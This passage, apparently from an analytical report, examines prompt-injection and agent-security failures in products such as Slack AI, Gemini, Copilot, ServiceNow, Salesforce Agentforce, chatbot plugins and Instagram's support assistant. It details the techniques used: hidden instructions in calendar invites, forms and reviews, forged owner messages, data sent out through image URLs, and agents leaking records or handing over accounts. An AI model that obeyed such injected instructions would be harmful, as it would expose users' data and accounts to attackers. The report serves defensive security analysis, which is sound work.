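Other makers of office software have had similar failures. Slack, the workplace messaging service, sold an assistant that answered questions from a company's messages. In August 2024 PromptArmor showed that a member of a workspace could influence the answers colleagues received by posting instructions in a public channel. If a colleague had stored an access key in a private channel and later asked the assistant for it, the answer could contain a link with the key in its address, which would send the key to the attacker if the colleague clicked it.

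Slack first replied that members were meant to be able to search public channels, including ones they had not joined. This was true, and the rule had been safe while only people read the search results. Slack released a patch at about the time PromptArmor published, within roughly a week of the first report. In the same month, Slack had started letting the assistant read uploaded files, so an attacker might no longer have needed an account, because a member could have uploaded a malicious document from outside without knowing what was in it.

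By the time of that attack, vendors had been fixing leaks through links and images for more than a year. Blocking links to unknown sites in the assistant's answers would have stopped the attack. Like OpenAI in its 2023 answer to Rehberger, Slack defended a function by citing its original purpose and overlooked what an attacker could do with it through an injected instruction.

In January 2026, the security company Miggo described an attack on Google Workspace that used no outside web address. The attacker sent a calendar invitation with instructions in its description. When the recipient asked Gemini about their schedule, Gemini read the invitation along with the rest of the calendar. It wrote a summary of the recipient's private meetings into a new calendar event, then gave a harmless answer about whether the time was free. Under many companies' settings, the attacker could open the new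 event and read the summary. Google fixed the flaw after Miggo reported it.

Blocking pictures, links and network connections would not have stopped the theft, because the data left through Google Calendar's normal function for creating events. That function was safe when only the calendar's owner could call it, much like the compiler in Hardy's story. Researchers had already publicly used calendar invitations to take control of Gemini in August 2025. Asking the user to approve the event before Gemini created it would probably have stopped the theft, if the user had read the event. Unlike filtering picture addresses, requiring approval makes an assistant slower to use.

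### The answers side by side

Vendors seldom publish exactly what they changed. In the table, "probably" marks a conclusion drawn from the part that failed.

| Case | Technique public before release? | Known control that would have stopped it | What the vendor repaired | Time from report to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slack AI, 2024 | Yes | Blocking links to unknown sites | Not published | About a week |
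| EchoLeak, 2025 | Mostly; the use of a trusted service became public soon after release | Removing services that fetch outside addresses from the approved list | Code | About four months |
| Copilot's web page preview, 2025 | Yes | Blocking every outside request from the preview | Probably code | 140 days |
| Google Calendar, 2026 | Similar attacks, yes | The user's approval for new events | Not published | Not published |
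| Copilot and confidential emails, 2026 | No attack involved | Automatic tests of labelled emails in every folder | Code | About two weeks until the correction began |
| SearchLeak, 2026 | The web flaws, yes | Cleaning the answer before displaying it | Probably code | Not published |
| ChatMate, 2026 | Sandbox escapes in general, yes | Sound isolation, which is hard to build | Probably code | Not published |
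| CoSnitch, 2026 | Poisoned memory, yes | The user's approval before saving a memory | Not published | Not published |
| ReLeak through Bing, 2026 | Yes | Loading only addresses already known to be public | Probably code | 87 to 109 days |
| ReLeak through generated files, 2026 | In part | Stopping background software from following links in them | Probably code | 83 to 105 days |
| ReLeak through the code interpreter, 2026 | Sandbox escapes in general, yes | The network isolation that Microsoft had promised | Probably code | 28 to 50 days |

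In the attacks that relied on hidden text, the model followed an attacker's instructions, and no known control would have reliably prevented that. A review could still have prevented most of the thefts, because the attackers extracted the data through ordinary software that engineers knew how to restrict.

Microsoft's reviewers may have missed flaws for reasons other than lack of time. Rehberger cites a count of more than 80 products called Copilot, and he found that Copilot's protections varied with the program that displayed it. A company of that size could miss a route of attack because the engineers who closed it in one product never spoke to those who built the next. A fixed release date would make this worse by leaving teams less time to consult each other, but a slower company with the same divisions might make the same mistake. SearchLeak is the best evidence of a failure that more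 time should have prevented, because the person who reported the technique in one version of Copilot found it still working in another.

The repair times also suggest that these were more than small oversights. Microsoft can change its servers for every customer at once, yet it took about four months to fix EchoLeak and nearly five to fix the preview. Some of that time went on reproducing the attack and checking that the repair did not break other products. A vendor that had checked before release which parts of its software would fetch an outside address could have made the same change before any customer depended on the old behaviour.

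## Customer-service tools: would a review have caught the flaws?

Attackers got data out of Copilot mainly through the ordinary software around the model. Aaron Costello leads security research at AppOmni, which sells protection for online business software. In an article for the company about a flaw he found in ServiceNow, he argues more broadly that AI agents "significantly amplify the impact of traditional security flaws". If he is right, a reviewer who knows little about language models could prevent much of the harm by finding familiar errors in the software before the vendor connects a model to it.

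Customer-service tools are a good test of this claim because they receive messages from strangers and often hold customers' records. The three questions are the same as for office software: was the technique public before release, would a known control have stopped the attack, and did the vendor repair ordinary code or change the model?

### An impostor in ServiceNow

Large organisations use ServiceNow's software to run their internal help desks. Its older chatbot, Virtual Agent, works out what an employee wants but can only start procedures that a developer has laid out in advance, such as resetting a password or filing a ticket. Employees can also reach Virtual Agent from programs such as Slack, without logging in to ServiceNow.

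This requires two checks. The outside program has to prove that it may connect, which it can do with a secret that serves as its password. ServiceNow also has to identify the employee who is writing, so that the chatbot acts with that person's permissions.

When ServiceNow added AI agents, it reused the chatbot's interface so that outside software could communicate with them. Costello's attack depended on four features of the resulting system.

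1. ServiceNow set up new connections for the agents and gave them the same unchanging secret at every customer. Anyone who learned it could send messages to any customer that had those connections active.
2. The connections accepted an email address as proof of identity. A stranger who had the secret and gave an administrator's address became that administrator for the rest of the conversation, without a password or a second proof of identity.
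3. An internal chatbot procedure could start any active AI agent that the user had permission to run. People who knew the product had generally believed that an agent was reachable only where a customer had deployed it.
4. ServiceNow supplied sample agents with the application. One of them could create records in any table of the database, including the tables that list users and their powers.

Costello calls the risk from the shared secret and the email check on their own "relatively minimal". An impostor could at most have passed a message to a human support worker in someone else's name. The worker might have believed it, but the impostor would not have seen the reply, because the software sent replies to a preset address.

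The agent removed this obstacle, because an outsider could pose as an administrator and ask it, in plain language, to create a new account with an administrator's powers. The agent asked for confirmation before each change, but human approval is a useful safeguard only if the software knows who is approving. Here the agent was asking the impostor, who could send an approval without seeing the question.

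The model behaved correctly in carrying out a request from someone the software had identified as an administrator. There was no hidden text or prompt injection, so even a model that perfectly separated instructions from data would have done the same.

The agent still made the errors much more dangerous. The old chatbot offered a short list of procedures, while the agent could turn almost any request into a series of database changes. The agent also supplied the new account's internal identifier, which was needed to give the account its powers. The impostor could not see this identifier, but the agent had it from the previous step.

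Costello reported the flaw on October 23, 2025, and ServiceNow fixed it on October 30 by changing the secrets and removing the sample agent. The Hacker News found no evidence that anyone had exploited it. The public record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), gives ServiceNow's severity score of 9.3 and files the flaw under "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges", a category that isn't specific to AI. AppOmni calls it the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found so far. AppOmni has a commercial interest in that claim because it sells a product that protects ServiceNow's agents, but ServiceNow's own score also indicates a very severe flaw.

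All three answers reflect badly on ServiceNow's review. Engineers have warned against shared default passwords for decades. A different secret for each customer, or a second proof of identity, would have blocked or greatly hindered the impostor. The repair took a week and changed settings rather than the model.

The interface was old, but ServiceNow introduced the faulty connections with its agent application, so a review of the new feature alone should have found them. The word "amplify" could wrongly suggest that the errors were already in the old product and were harmless until AI was added. Costello assumes the company wanted to make the connection seamless for users. If so, the cause was a preference for convenience, which a later release date might not have changed.

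AppOmni had described a different weakness in ServiceNow about two months before ServiceNow's public advisory. Under default settings, hidden text could lead one agent to recruit a more powerful one for a malicious task. This attack did rely on misleading a model, and to catch it, a reviewer would have needed to know that agents could pass work to each other.

### Chatbots on ten thousand websites

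ServiceNow is one large vendor, and its flaw might have been unusual. *When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025), a study from the University of California, Santa Barbara, examined 17 plugins of the kind small businesses use to add a chatbot to an existing website. Seven were for WordPress, the most widely used system for building websites, and ten worked on any site.

The researchers searched an August 2024 archive of the public web for traces of these chatbot plugins in pages' code and found 10,417 sites. By April 2025 the number had grown to 17,474. The sites included universities, local governments and airports. When the researchers checked 200 sites by hand, 125 had a working chatbot, and some of the rest had run out of credit with OpenAI.

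The team then installed each plugin on a site of its own and monitored the traffic between the visitor's browser and the server. A web server doesn't automatically keep a visitor's earlier messages, so a chatbot's developer has to store the conversation somewhere. Eight plugins, used by 8,000 of the sites, stored at least part of it in the visitor's browser and sent it back with each new message. None checked whether the visitor had altered it.

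A visitor could therefore rewrite the conversation, and in seven of the eight plugins could add messages that looked like instructions from the site's owner. The instruction hierarchy, which ranks the owner's instructions above the user's, depends on labels that identify who wrote each message. Developers don't train models to handle an attacker whose messages carry the owner's label.

Kaya and colleagues tried this on 300 live sites that used the most popular plugin. They asked each chatbot to reveal its hidden instructions, a fairly harmless goal. Asking plainly worked on 1% of the sites. Adding a forged message from the owner worked on 56%, and adding a forged earlier reply from the chatbot worked on 55%.

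An ordinary error in these plugins made the model much easier to mislead, whereas in ServiceNow the harm from ordinary errors increased because an agent was present.

### What the laboratory tests added

For riskier attacks, the researchers built a simulated shop with 35 product pages from a maker of water bottles. They tested 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, running each combination ten times. In one attack, a visitor tried to get the sales chatbot to do free programming work. In another, the visitor tried to make it use a tool meant for routine notifications to post a malicious link in a channel the whole company could read.

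They also tested three versions of the owner's instructions, two of them based on instructions they had collected from live sites. The table shows average success rates across the 11 models.

| Owner's instructions | Free programming, forged chatbot reply | Free programming, ordinary message | Malicious link, forged chatbot reply | Malicious link, ordinary message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 59% | 10% | 48% | 37% |
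| Strict about the chatbot's role | 38% | 0% | 67% | 38% |
| Strict, with a ban on programming | 15% | 0% | 71% | 37% |

Forgery raised the success rate in every row. It had the greatest effect when the attacker posed as the site's owner, which only OpenAI's interface allowed. With loose instructions, OpenAI's five models wrote the program in 98% of runs when the attacker did this, and in none when the attacker sent an ordinary message. Across the study, exploiting this flaw made attacks three to eight times as successful.

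Stricter instructions worked well at keeping people from using the chatbot for free programming help, but they did nothing to protect the notification tool. An owner who tested the chatbot by asking it to write a computer program would have seen it refuse and might have concluded that it was safe.

The tool results also differed greatly between models. Given an ordinary message and loose instructions, OpenAI's models posted the malicious link in 2% of runs, Anthropic's in 33% and Google's in 100%. These runs involved no forgery, so correct web code would not have prevented the failures. The results are evidence that the failures came partly from the models, but they cover only models available in 2025, with ten runs of each combination.

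### Reviews that a chatbot reads

Most of the plugins can also copy text from a business's website. Fifteen of the 17 did this without separating the owner's text from text that outsiders had added, such as customer reviews. A rival could therefore put instructions in a product review, and the chatbot might later read them to another user.

To see how many shops were exposed, the team took 100 that used the most popular plugin and had a working chatbot. Of these, 36 displayed customers' reviews or comments on their product pages. The researchers asked the chatbots about existing complaints, without planting any, and 13 of the 100 gave details that came from the reviews. Allowing for sampling error, the true share among such shops is plausibly between about 8% and 21%. It may be higher still, because the team asked each chatbot at most five questions and some refused to discuss customers.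 The figure counts shops that an attacker could have reached, whether or not anyone had attacked them.

Seven plugins made the problem worse by giving copied text the same status as the owner's instructions. Model makers provide a less trusted place for such text, intended for tool results. In a laboratory test, a fake review contained instructions for the chatbot to search for a competing brand and show the customer the results. When the program added the review to loosely written instructions, the attack succeeded 41% of the time. Putting the review in the less trusted place reduced that to 13%, and also using strict instructions reduced it to 6%.

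An experienced web engineer would know at once that a server must not trust what a browser sends it, but might well not know where in a model's context to put a product review. Model makers explain this in their documentation, and it takes only hours to learn, but someone has to know to look for it. Even correct placement makes an attack less likely to succeed without ruling it out.

### How the developers responded

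Kaya and colleagues told the eight developers about forged conversations in October 2024. Four replied within three days. By December the developer of the most popular plugin had moved the conversation to its own servers, which fixed the problem for about half of the affected sites. The developer of another widely used plugin said some customers' workflows relied on changing messages, which made the repair "a delicate balance". It left the weakness in place and added a warning to its logs. The others either didn't reply or had not fixed the problem when the researchers wrote up the study.

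The team told two developers about the problem with reviews, but neither took steps against it, including the one that had acted quickly on forgery. Separating reviews from product descriptions is harder than moving a conversation to a server. The researchers built a program that uses a language model to find the parts of a page that outsiders write. It made one false identification on 30 pages from ten shops and cost about five cents a page. Rewriting the tools' instructions to forbid misuse also reduced successful attacks by 40 to 75%. The conference's reviewers noted that nobody had yet tested these defences against strong attackers who adapt to them.

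The plugins are only mixed evidence that competition is to blame. The two most popular WordPress plugins in the study each had more than ten CVEs for conventional web flaws, and researchers had found WordPress plugins insecure long before chatbots. One of the 17 plugins sent the site owner's OpenAI key, which works like a password for a paid account, to every visitor's browser. These look like the habits of small developers without much security expertise, which they would not have gained with an extra month.

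The most popular plugin gained tools in February 2025, and its default instructions for them were easy to override. By April, 144 chatbots were using tools, and 42 of those used tools that site owners had built themselves, such as order tracking. The developer was adding capabilities faster than it was fixing known weaknesses, as the competition view predicts. Site owners could not easily object, because none of the plugins with the forgery flaw had shown forged messages in their control panels.

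The researchers left out the biggest suppliers, Zendesk, Intercom and Tidio, because those products are more expensive and complex and, in their judgement, generally less prone to these risks. They didn't test that judgement, so the results describe the cheaper end of the market.

### The same mistakes at larger companies

Companies with more money and staff do not always write better code. In 2025 the British security firm Pen Test Partners examined the chatbot of Eurostar, which runs trains through the Channel Tunnel. TechRadar's *Eurostar chatbot security flaws almost left customers exposed to possible security threats* reports that the chatbot properly checked only the most recent messages, so a visitor could rewrite earlier ones. The plugins had much the same flaw. Visitors could also make Eurostar's chat window run code.

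Eurostar had not connected the chatbot to customer records, so there was little to steal. A developer who writes as mldangelo objected that Pen Test Partners had shown no harm and no access to anyone else's data, and that several findings described what could happen if the chatbot had more capabilities. That is a fair criticism of the severity, but Costello's argument is about this situation. ServiceNow's errors would also have looked minor without the agent. A reviewer who dismisses such an error should record that the decision holds only until someone connects the chatbot to bookings.

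Lenovo's support chatbot, Lena, had a more serious flaw. The OECD's *Lenovo AI Chatbot Vulnerability Exposes Users to Cyberattacks* (2025) describes how attackers could combine prompt injection with cross-site scripting to steal session cookies, which keep a person logged in. Web developers have long prevented such scripting by converting customers' text before displaying it. Lenovo needed to do the same with its chatbot's answers, which outsiders could influence. Lenovo has since fixed the flaw.

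### A five-dollar web address

Salesforce's Agentforce adds AI agents to the company's customer database. Many Salesforce customers have a Web-to-Lead form on their websites, which puts enquiries from potential buyers straight into that database. In July 2025 the security company Noma hid instructions in the form's description field, which accepts up to 42,000 characters.

The attack, ForcedLeak, took effect only when an employee asked the agent to look at the enquiry and answer its questions. The agent then looked up other potential customers' email addresses and put them in an image URL. The Hacker News reported a severity score of 9.4. Willison, in *ForcedLeak*, called the attack a "classic" example of a leak through images, a technique publicly known since 2023.

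Salesforce had restricted which sites could supply pictures, as vendors had learned to do. But its list of approved addresses included one whose registration had expired, and Noma bought it for $5. Noma's report, which Nytro (2025) reposted as *ForcedLeak*, says the theft would have been impossible without bypassing this list. The list also approved every address in Amazon's cloud service, where anyone can rent space, so an attacker might have succeeded without the expired address.

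ForcedLeak fits Costello's description better than the ServiceNow case does. Leaving an expired address on a list of picture sources was a maintenance oversight, and it mattered little while strangers couldn't make an employee's screen request a picture from that address. Once an agent could write such a request on a stranger's behalf, the stranger could use it to get data out of the database. A short program could have checked every night whether the company still owned the addresses on the list.

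Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* says Salesforce fixed the problem by September 8, within 42 days of the report. The company took back the address and stopped its agents from sending output to untrusted sites, but neither change made the model harder to mislead.

Another company, Capsule Security, soon showed that this repair was incomplete. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) describes how instructions in a public enquiry form again made Agentforce disclose customer records, this time by email. Salesforce had blocked untrusted web addresses, but an agent that read strangers' enquiries could still send messages. According to Claw Times, Salesforce then required a person's confirmation by default before an agent acts by email. A reviewer who had listed every way data could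 leave, rather than checking only pictures, would have included email, since sending messages is one of a sales agent's main tasks.

### Agents that customers build themselves

In the cases so far, a vendor or website owner could have reviewed a finished product. But Microsoft's Copilot Studio lets an organisation's employees build agents by describing them in ordinary language, so the person who decides what an agent can access may never have heard of a security review.

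In October 2024 Microsoft released a video about a customer-service agent that the consulting firm McKinsey had built with Copilot Studio. Researchers at the security company Zenity built a simplified replica and attacked it. According to Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer*, the replica read every email arriving in an inbox, looked up the customer in the researchers' own Salesforce database and forwarded the request to the right employee.

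An email with hidden instructions made the replica send back a complete file of account managers. Another made it search the database and send dozens of customer records to the attacker. Nobody had to open or approve anything. Zenity never touched McKinsey's system, which may have had safeguards that the replica lacked. The result therefore shows what the published design allowed, not that McKinsey was vulnerable.

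Zenity recommends limiting which senders can trigger an agent. This is awkward for customer service, where anyone may need to write in. Limiting which addresses the agent can email would be less disruptive. If the agent's job was to forward requests to colleagues, it never needed to email an outside address, and an ordinary rule outside the model could have blocked such emails.

Microsoft rated the flaw critical, paid Zenity $8,000 and fixed it on April 24, 2025, 62 days after the report. Zenity's tests suggest that the fix was mainly a filter that recognised the malicious emails. If so, Microsoft chose a probabilistic defence that needed no change to customers' agents. Capsule later got another Copilot Studio agent to leak customer data through a form in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service. According to Claw Times, Capsule reported that flaw on November 24, 2025, and Microsoft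 patched it on January 15, 2026.

Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) describes a test on an imaginary travel agency, with invented customers and card numbers. The agent could look up reservations by number, using a tool Tenable had chosen that seemed to fetch only one record at a time. When the researchers asked for reservations 23 to 25, the agent used the tool three times and returned three customers' card details. They also got it to reduce the price of a trip from $1,000 to zero, which it could do because its permission to edit a reservation covered the price.

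Ynetnews' *Free flights, leaking credit card data* adds that the agent had strict instructions to verify customers' identities. A conventional booking site's code checks that the reservation belongs to the logged-in customer and refuses any change to the price. Tenable's agent had no such checks in code and relied on instructions to the model instead.

Tenable designed the agent itself, so the test shows that Copilot Studio permits this mistake but not how often real customers make it. Tenable also sells a product for finding such risks. *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection*, an Office 365 IT Pros article by an independent specialist who distrusts security companies' overhyped reports, took Zenity's work seriously because Microsoft had. The article says that security and governance "struggle to keep up with the pace of innovation". It recommends letting only a limited group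 build agents and having someone check each one before publication.

### Which errors needed new expertise

The table applies the three questions to the main cases. For Zenity's replica, it gives the repair that Zenity inferred from its tests.

| Case | Technique public before release? | Known control that would have stopped it | What the vendor repaired | Time from report to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
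| ServiceNow, 2025 | Yes | A second proof of identity | Settings, and removal of the sample agent | 7 days |
| Forged conversations in plugins, 2024 | Yes | Keeping the conversation on the server | Code, in the most popular plugin | About two months |
| Customer reviews in plugins | Yes, for most sites | Leaving reviews out of what the chatbot reads | Nothing | Not repaired |
| ForcedLeak, 2025 | Yes | Removing addresses the company no longer owned or controlled | Code and the approved list | At most 42 days |
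| Zenity's replica, 2025 | Yes | Letting the agent email only colleagues | Probably a filter | 62 days |
| Tenable's travel agency, 2025 | Yes | Checking in code who owns a reservation | Not applicable | Not applicable |

A competent reviewer with no special knowledge of AI should have found the shared secret, the forged conversations, the expired address, the unconverted text in Lenovo's chat window and the missing ownership check. Each breaks a rule that web developers have taught for years. Costello's argument is convincing for these errors. The flaw in the models is a poor excuse for them, because in ServiceNow the model was not misled.

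Other problems required newer knowledge to catch. A reviewer had to know that a chatbot that refuses to write programs may still misuse its tools, that copied text should go in the less trusted part of the context, and that models differ greatly in how easily a visitor can misdirect them. None of this was secret, but web engineers were not normally taught it, and some of it became clear only when Kaya's team measured it. Small developers who bought access to a model and followed its basic instructions could have missed these points without being careless.

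Zenity's replica fits Costello's argument least well because it contained no conventional software bug. The inbox, the database and the email tool all worked as intended. The danger came from giving one agent all three, so checking each part for bugs would not have revealed it. A reviewer could still have found the problem in an afternoon by considering what a stranger's email might cause the agent to do. In Copilot Studio, though, the employee who builds the agent has to do this review, and may have no one to consult.

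## What the failures have cost, and who has paid

Zenity attacked a replica, and most of the researchers who broke into Copilot used accounts they controlled. Their work proves that theft was possible, but not that anyone lost anything. Public records often fail to separate possible thefts from actual ones. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, classes Varonis's August 2026 research as an incident. The entry's explanation, written by an AI system, is that the research indicated "realized harm or at least a direct pathway to harm". An earlier entry, OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data*, treats a demonstration by Rehberger and others as an actual theft. A count of such entries therefore partly measures the amount of research being done.

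### Three levels of harm and a rule for counting

It helps to sort cases by what happened to real people.

- **Demonstration:** a researcher makes an attack work on accounts or data that the researcher controls.
- **Confirmed exposure:** real people's data in a running product was open to someone with no right to it, and either an outsider saw it or the vendor warned customers that one might have.
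- **Confirmed theft or loss:** an attacker took data, seized an account or cost somebody money.

This section covers only failures caused by a language-model feature in an existing product, or by the connections that feature uses to reach other software.

This rule excludes a breach at Bee Cheng Hiang, a Singapore food company. Chee (2026), in *Bee Cheng Hiang customers' e-mail addresses exposed*, reports that in April 2026 the company revealed more than 95,000 customers' email addresses to other customers. An employee had asked an AI tool to write a program for sending marketing emails in batches, but hadn't told it to hide the recipients from each other, so each customer could see the addresses of everyone in their batch of 1,000. The employee tested the program by reading activity logs, without looking at a test email, and nobody else checked the work.

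Singapore's data protection regulator says this was the first AI-related breach reported to it, and it accepted the company's promise to improve. AI wrote the faulty code, but no language model handled the addresses when the emails went out. A human programmer could have misplaced the same few brackets. The breach exposed addresses and is a good example of poor review, but AI-written code is a separate problem from adding language models to products.

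### Instagram's support assistant

The clearest case of confirmed loss comes from Instagram. In March 2026 its owner, Meta, introduced an AI support assistant that could deal with account problems. According to Krebs on Security (2026), attackers connected through a server near the account holder's home town, asked to reset the password and opened a chat with the assistant. They then told it to link the account to a new email address, and it sent that address a code that let them choose a new password.

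*Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that Meta told Maine's attorney general it had notified at least 20,225 people. The attacks lasted from around April 17 until early June. Attackers could read private messages and see details such as dates of birth, though Meta said it did not know what personal information they had viewed.

Meta wrote in its notice that the assistant "worked properly and functioned as intended". It blamed "a separate code path" that failed to check whether the new email address belonged to the account holder. If this is accurate, the model did not cause the breach, and a model that nobody could mislead would not have prevented it. Tenable's imaginary travel agency lacked a similar check. A reviewer could have found the fault in Meta's system by asking the assistant to send a code to a stranger's address.

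Meta's explanation is a poor defence of its review, though. Someone connected the assistant to a function that could give away an account, and either nobody tried the obvious abuse or nobody acted on the result. The public evidence does not show whether a deadline was to blame. A security blog quoted by Krebs on Security suggests another motive, Instagram's poor human support, which could take weeks to recover an account.

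Account holders suffered most of the known harm. Attackers defaced the accounts of the Obama White House and a senior member of the US Space Force, and claimed to have taken short account names worth more than half a million dollars in total. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* reports that more users lost access after Meta announced a fix, according to those users. Meta eventually switched the assistant off and removed its ability to reset accounts. The attack failed against accounts that required a second proof of identity, but that protection was optional.

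### Stolen connections at Drift

The thefts through Drift affected far more organisations, but they did not involve the model. Drift is a website chatbot that the sales software company Salesloft bought in 2024. It passes visitors' conversations to programs such as Salesforce, so it holds tokens that give it access to its customers' other systems.

The Record's *Salesloft* reports that an intruder had access to a Salesloft account on GitHub, a service for storing code, from March to June 2025. The intruder later got into Drift's cloud systems and stole the tokens. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that from August 8 until at least August 18, the intruder exported large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce databases and searched it for passwords and keys to other services. The intruder also read email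 in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

Larsen told The Record that Google knew of at least 700 victims. They included Tenable, Rubrik and Cato Networks, all of which have exposed flaws in other companies' assistants. Much of the stolen data came from support tickets, in which customers sometimes include passwords.

The Drift breach counts under the rule because the thief used the chatbot's connections. But it is weak evidence about language models, because a chat window staffed entirely by people could have held the same tokens. It is much better support for the warning Opet gave about such tokens four months earlier.

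The victims had to do much of the cleanup. Krebs on Security (2025) reports that the thief also had working tokens for hundreds of other services that customers could connect to Salesloft, including Slack and Microsoft's cloud. In its first alert, on August 20, Salesloft asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but did not tell them that tokens had been stolen. Customers who thought this was routine maintenance could have lost six days before Google's warning.

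Trend Micro explains that one customer, the login software company Okta, had set its Salesforce database to accept the token only from approved network addresses. The thief tried the token from another address and failed. This deterministic defence worked even though the supplier had lost the token.

Lawsuits may shift some of the cost back to the software companies. *Salesloft, AppFolio Face Class Action Over Data Breach* (Caulder, 2025) describes a proposed class action over the data of more than 72,000 people who had dealt with customers of AppFolio, a maker of property software. Most of those people had probably never heard of Drift. Security Boulevard reported in September 2025 that almost two dozen plaintiffs were also suing Salesforce over several compromises of outside apps, although Google had found no flaw in the core Salesforce platform. Salesloft took Drift offline for a time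 and later said it would phase the product out as part of a partnership with another AI company, so the breach may not have been the reason.

### Asana's open door between customers

Asana sells project-planning software. On May 1, 2025, it released a server that let AI assistants read and change its customers' data through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to other software. UpGuard (2025) reports that a bug, apparently present from the start, could let one organisation's users see another's projects and tasks. Asana found the bug on June 4 and took the server offline. It notified customers on June 16.

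About 1,000 customers were affected, according to TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data*, though there was no sign that anyone had viewed another customer's data. Asana offered customers its logs so that they could investigate, and asked them to delete any data that wasn't theirs. Customers therefore lost staff time, while Asana paid for the repair and went without a new feature for a while.

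Keeping customers' data separate is one of the oldest requirements for online business software. Before release, a tester with accounts at two made-up companies could have checked whether Asana's server did this, but might have missed the fault if it appeared only in rare conditions. Asana has since replaced the server with a version whose tokens work nowhere else, so a thief could do less with a stolen one.

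### The McDonald's hiring chatbot

McHire, the hiring website for most McDonald's franchises, uses a chatbot called Olivia, made by Paradox.ai. Headlines about the site cited 64 million job applications. In ian.sh's *Would you like an IDOR with that?*, researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry describe spending a few hours on the site in June 2025. They guessed that an administrator's username and password were both "123456". After logging in, they found that each applicant had a number, and that changing the number in a request brought up another applicant's name, contact details and chat.

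The researchers could have reached the 64 million records, but Paradox.ai says in *Responsible Security Update* (2025) that they downloaded seven, five of which contained personal information, and that nobody else had used the account. The confirmed exposure is therefore five people's data.

The breach involving the Olivia chatbot probably does not meet the counting rule, although newspapers called it an AI breach because the company sold a chatbot. The researchers tried to inject instructions into Olivia and failed, apparently because it could only choose from prepared replies. The weak password protected an ordinary administration page, and nobody had logged in to the test account since 2019, well before companies began adding large language models to products like this.

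The Paradox.ai case also makes Anderson's doubts about evaluations that vendors pay for look reasonable. Krebs on Security (2025) reports that the company had passed two demanding security audits in 2019. The company said it did not hold its contractors to its own standards then. Its penetration tests, in which hired testers attack a product, also missed the flaw.

Paradox.ai accepted responsibility and says it fixed the problem within a few hours of hearing from the researchers. McDonald's said it was disappointed in its supplier. But a security adviser told Communications of the ACM that a vendor and its client normally share responsibility for default passwords, and that failures often occur when each assumes the other will deal with them.

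| Case | Highest confirmed harm | Does it count? | Who bore the known costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bee Cheng Hiang, 2026 | Exposure of over 95,000 addresses | No, AI-written code | Customers, and the company for its repairs |
| Instagram, 2026 | Takeover of accounts, 20,225 people notified | Yes | Mainly account holders |
| Drift, 2025 | Theft from at least 700 organisations | Yes, through its connections | Customers and people in their records; Salesloft in part |
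| Asana, 2025 | Possible exposure at about 1,000 customers | Yes, through its connections | Customers and Asana |
| McHire, 2025 | Exposure of five people's details | Probably not | Mainly Paradox.ai |

An attacker didn't need hidden text in any of the three cases that count. Drift lost credentials, Asana mixed up customers' data, and Instagram's software omitted a check. The confirmed harm so far fits Costello's argument about ordinary flaws better than the view that prompt injection is the main danger.

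### Injections on the live web

People plant prompt injections outside laboratories. Google looked for them in Common Crawl, an archive that saves two to three billion web pages a month. Its researchers searched for familiar phrases, such as an order to ignore instructions. Most of the matches came from articles about prompt injection, so the researchers had Gemini judge whether each phrase was out of place on its page, and people checked the results.

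Many of the genuine injections were pranks, such as instructions for an assistant to change its tone. Some website owners wanted assistants to recommend their business or leave their pages alone. One page was designed to trap AI visitors in an endless stream of text. A small number of injections were meant to steal data or delete files on a user's computer, but these were crude and often looked like experiments. Google did not find significant use of the data-stealing techniques that researchers published in 2025.

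Google reported a 32% rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026 but did not give the underlying counts, so the rise could represent a few pages or many. Google expects attacks to grow because assistants can now do more for an attacker and attackers can use AI agents to cut their costs.

In March 2026, the security company Palo Alto Networks reported an attempt with a financial motive. A scam page contained hidden instructions telling an AI system that checks advertisements to approve the page. Finding such instructions does not establish that any model obeyed them.

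Both searches covered public archives, so they would miss attacks on assistants in older products, which arrive in places like an email to a Copilot user or a help-desk ticket. Google's method also misses unfamiliar wording, which a skilled attacker would use. The results are decent evidence that mass attacks through public web pages were rare in early 2026, but they provide little evidence about careful attacks on a single company.

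### What "no known exploitation" proves

When vendors announce that they have fixed a flaw, they often say they know of no attacks that used it. How much weight this deserves depends on whether an attack would have left a trace and whether anyone checked.

Suppose attackers exploited 20 of every 100 flaws of some kind before vendors fixed them. If vendors can detect 30% of these cases from their logs, they find six and miss 14. They can then truthfully report no known exploitation for 94 flaws, 14 of which were exploited, so such a report lowers the chance that a flaw was exploited only from 20% to about 15%. If vendors can detect 95% of cases, they miss just one, and the chance falls to about 1%.

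Language-model features can leave few traces. One example is the lack of audit log entries for changes to Copilot's memory. In a zero-click theft, the browser's request looks like any other request for an image. A log that recorded only the employee's question would miss the attack, because the instruction came from an email.

The Drift investigation shows how much good records help. Larsen and colleagues found that the thief had deleted the jobs used to extract data, but the logs survived, so victims could work out what the thief had taken. On Instagram, by contrast, attackers seized accounts for about six weeks before the method became widely known, even though victims had every reason to complain. It would be harder for victims to notice that someone had quietly copied their email than that they had lost an account.

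The vendors' assurances still deserve some weight. A company that runs an assistant on its own servers can search every customer's records for a known attack, which no single customer could do. Thieves also tend to reveal themselves when they sell data, demand a ransom or use stolen passwords. If large thefts by prompt injection had been common since 2023, some would probably have surfaced by now. Small or targeted thefts might not have surfaced.

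### What breach reports measure

Two annual reports supply most of the figures that companies quote about breaches. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach* report for 2025, which drew on 600 organisations that had suffered a breach, put the average cost at $4.44 million worldwide and $10.22 million in the United States. The worldwide average consists of $1.47 million for detecting and investigating the breach, $1.38 million for lost business, $1.20 million for the response afterwards and $390,000 for notifying people.

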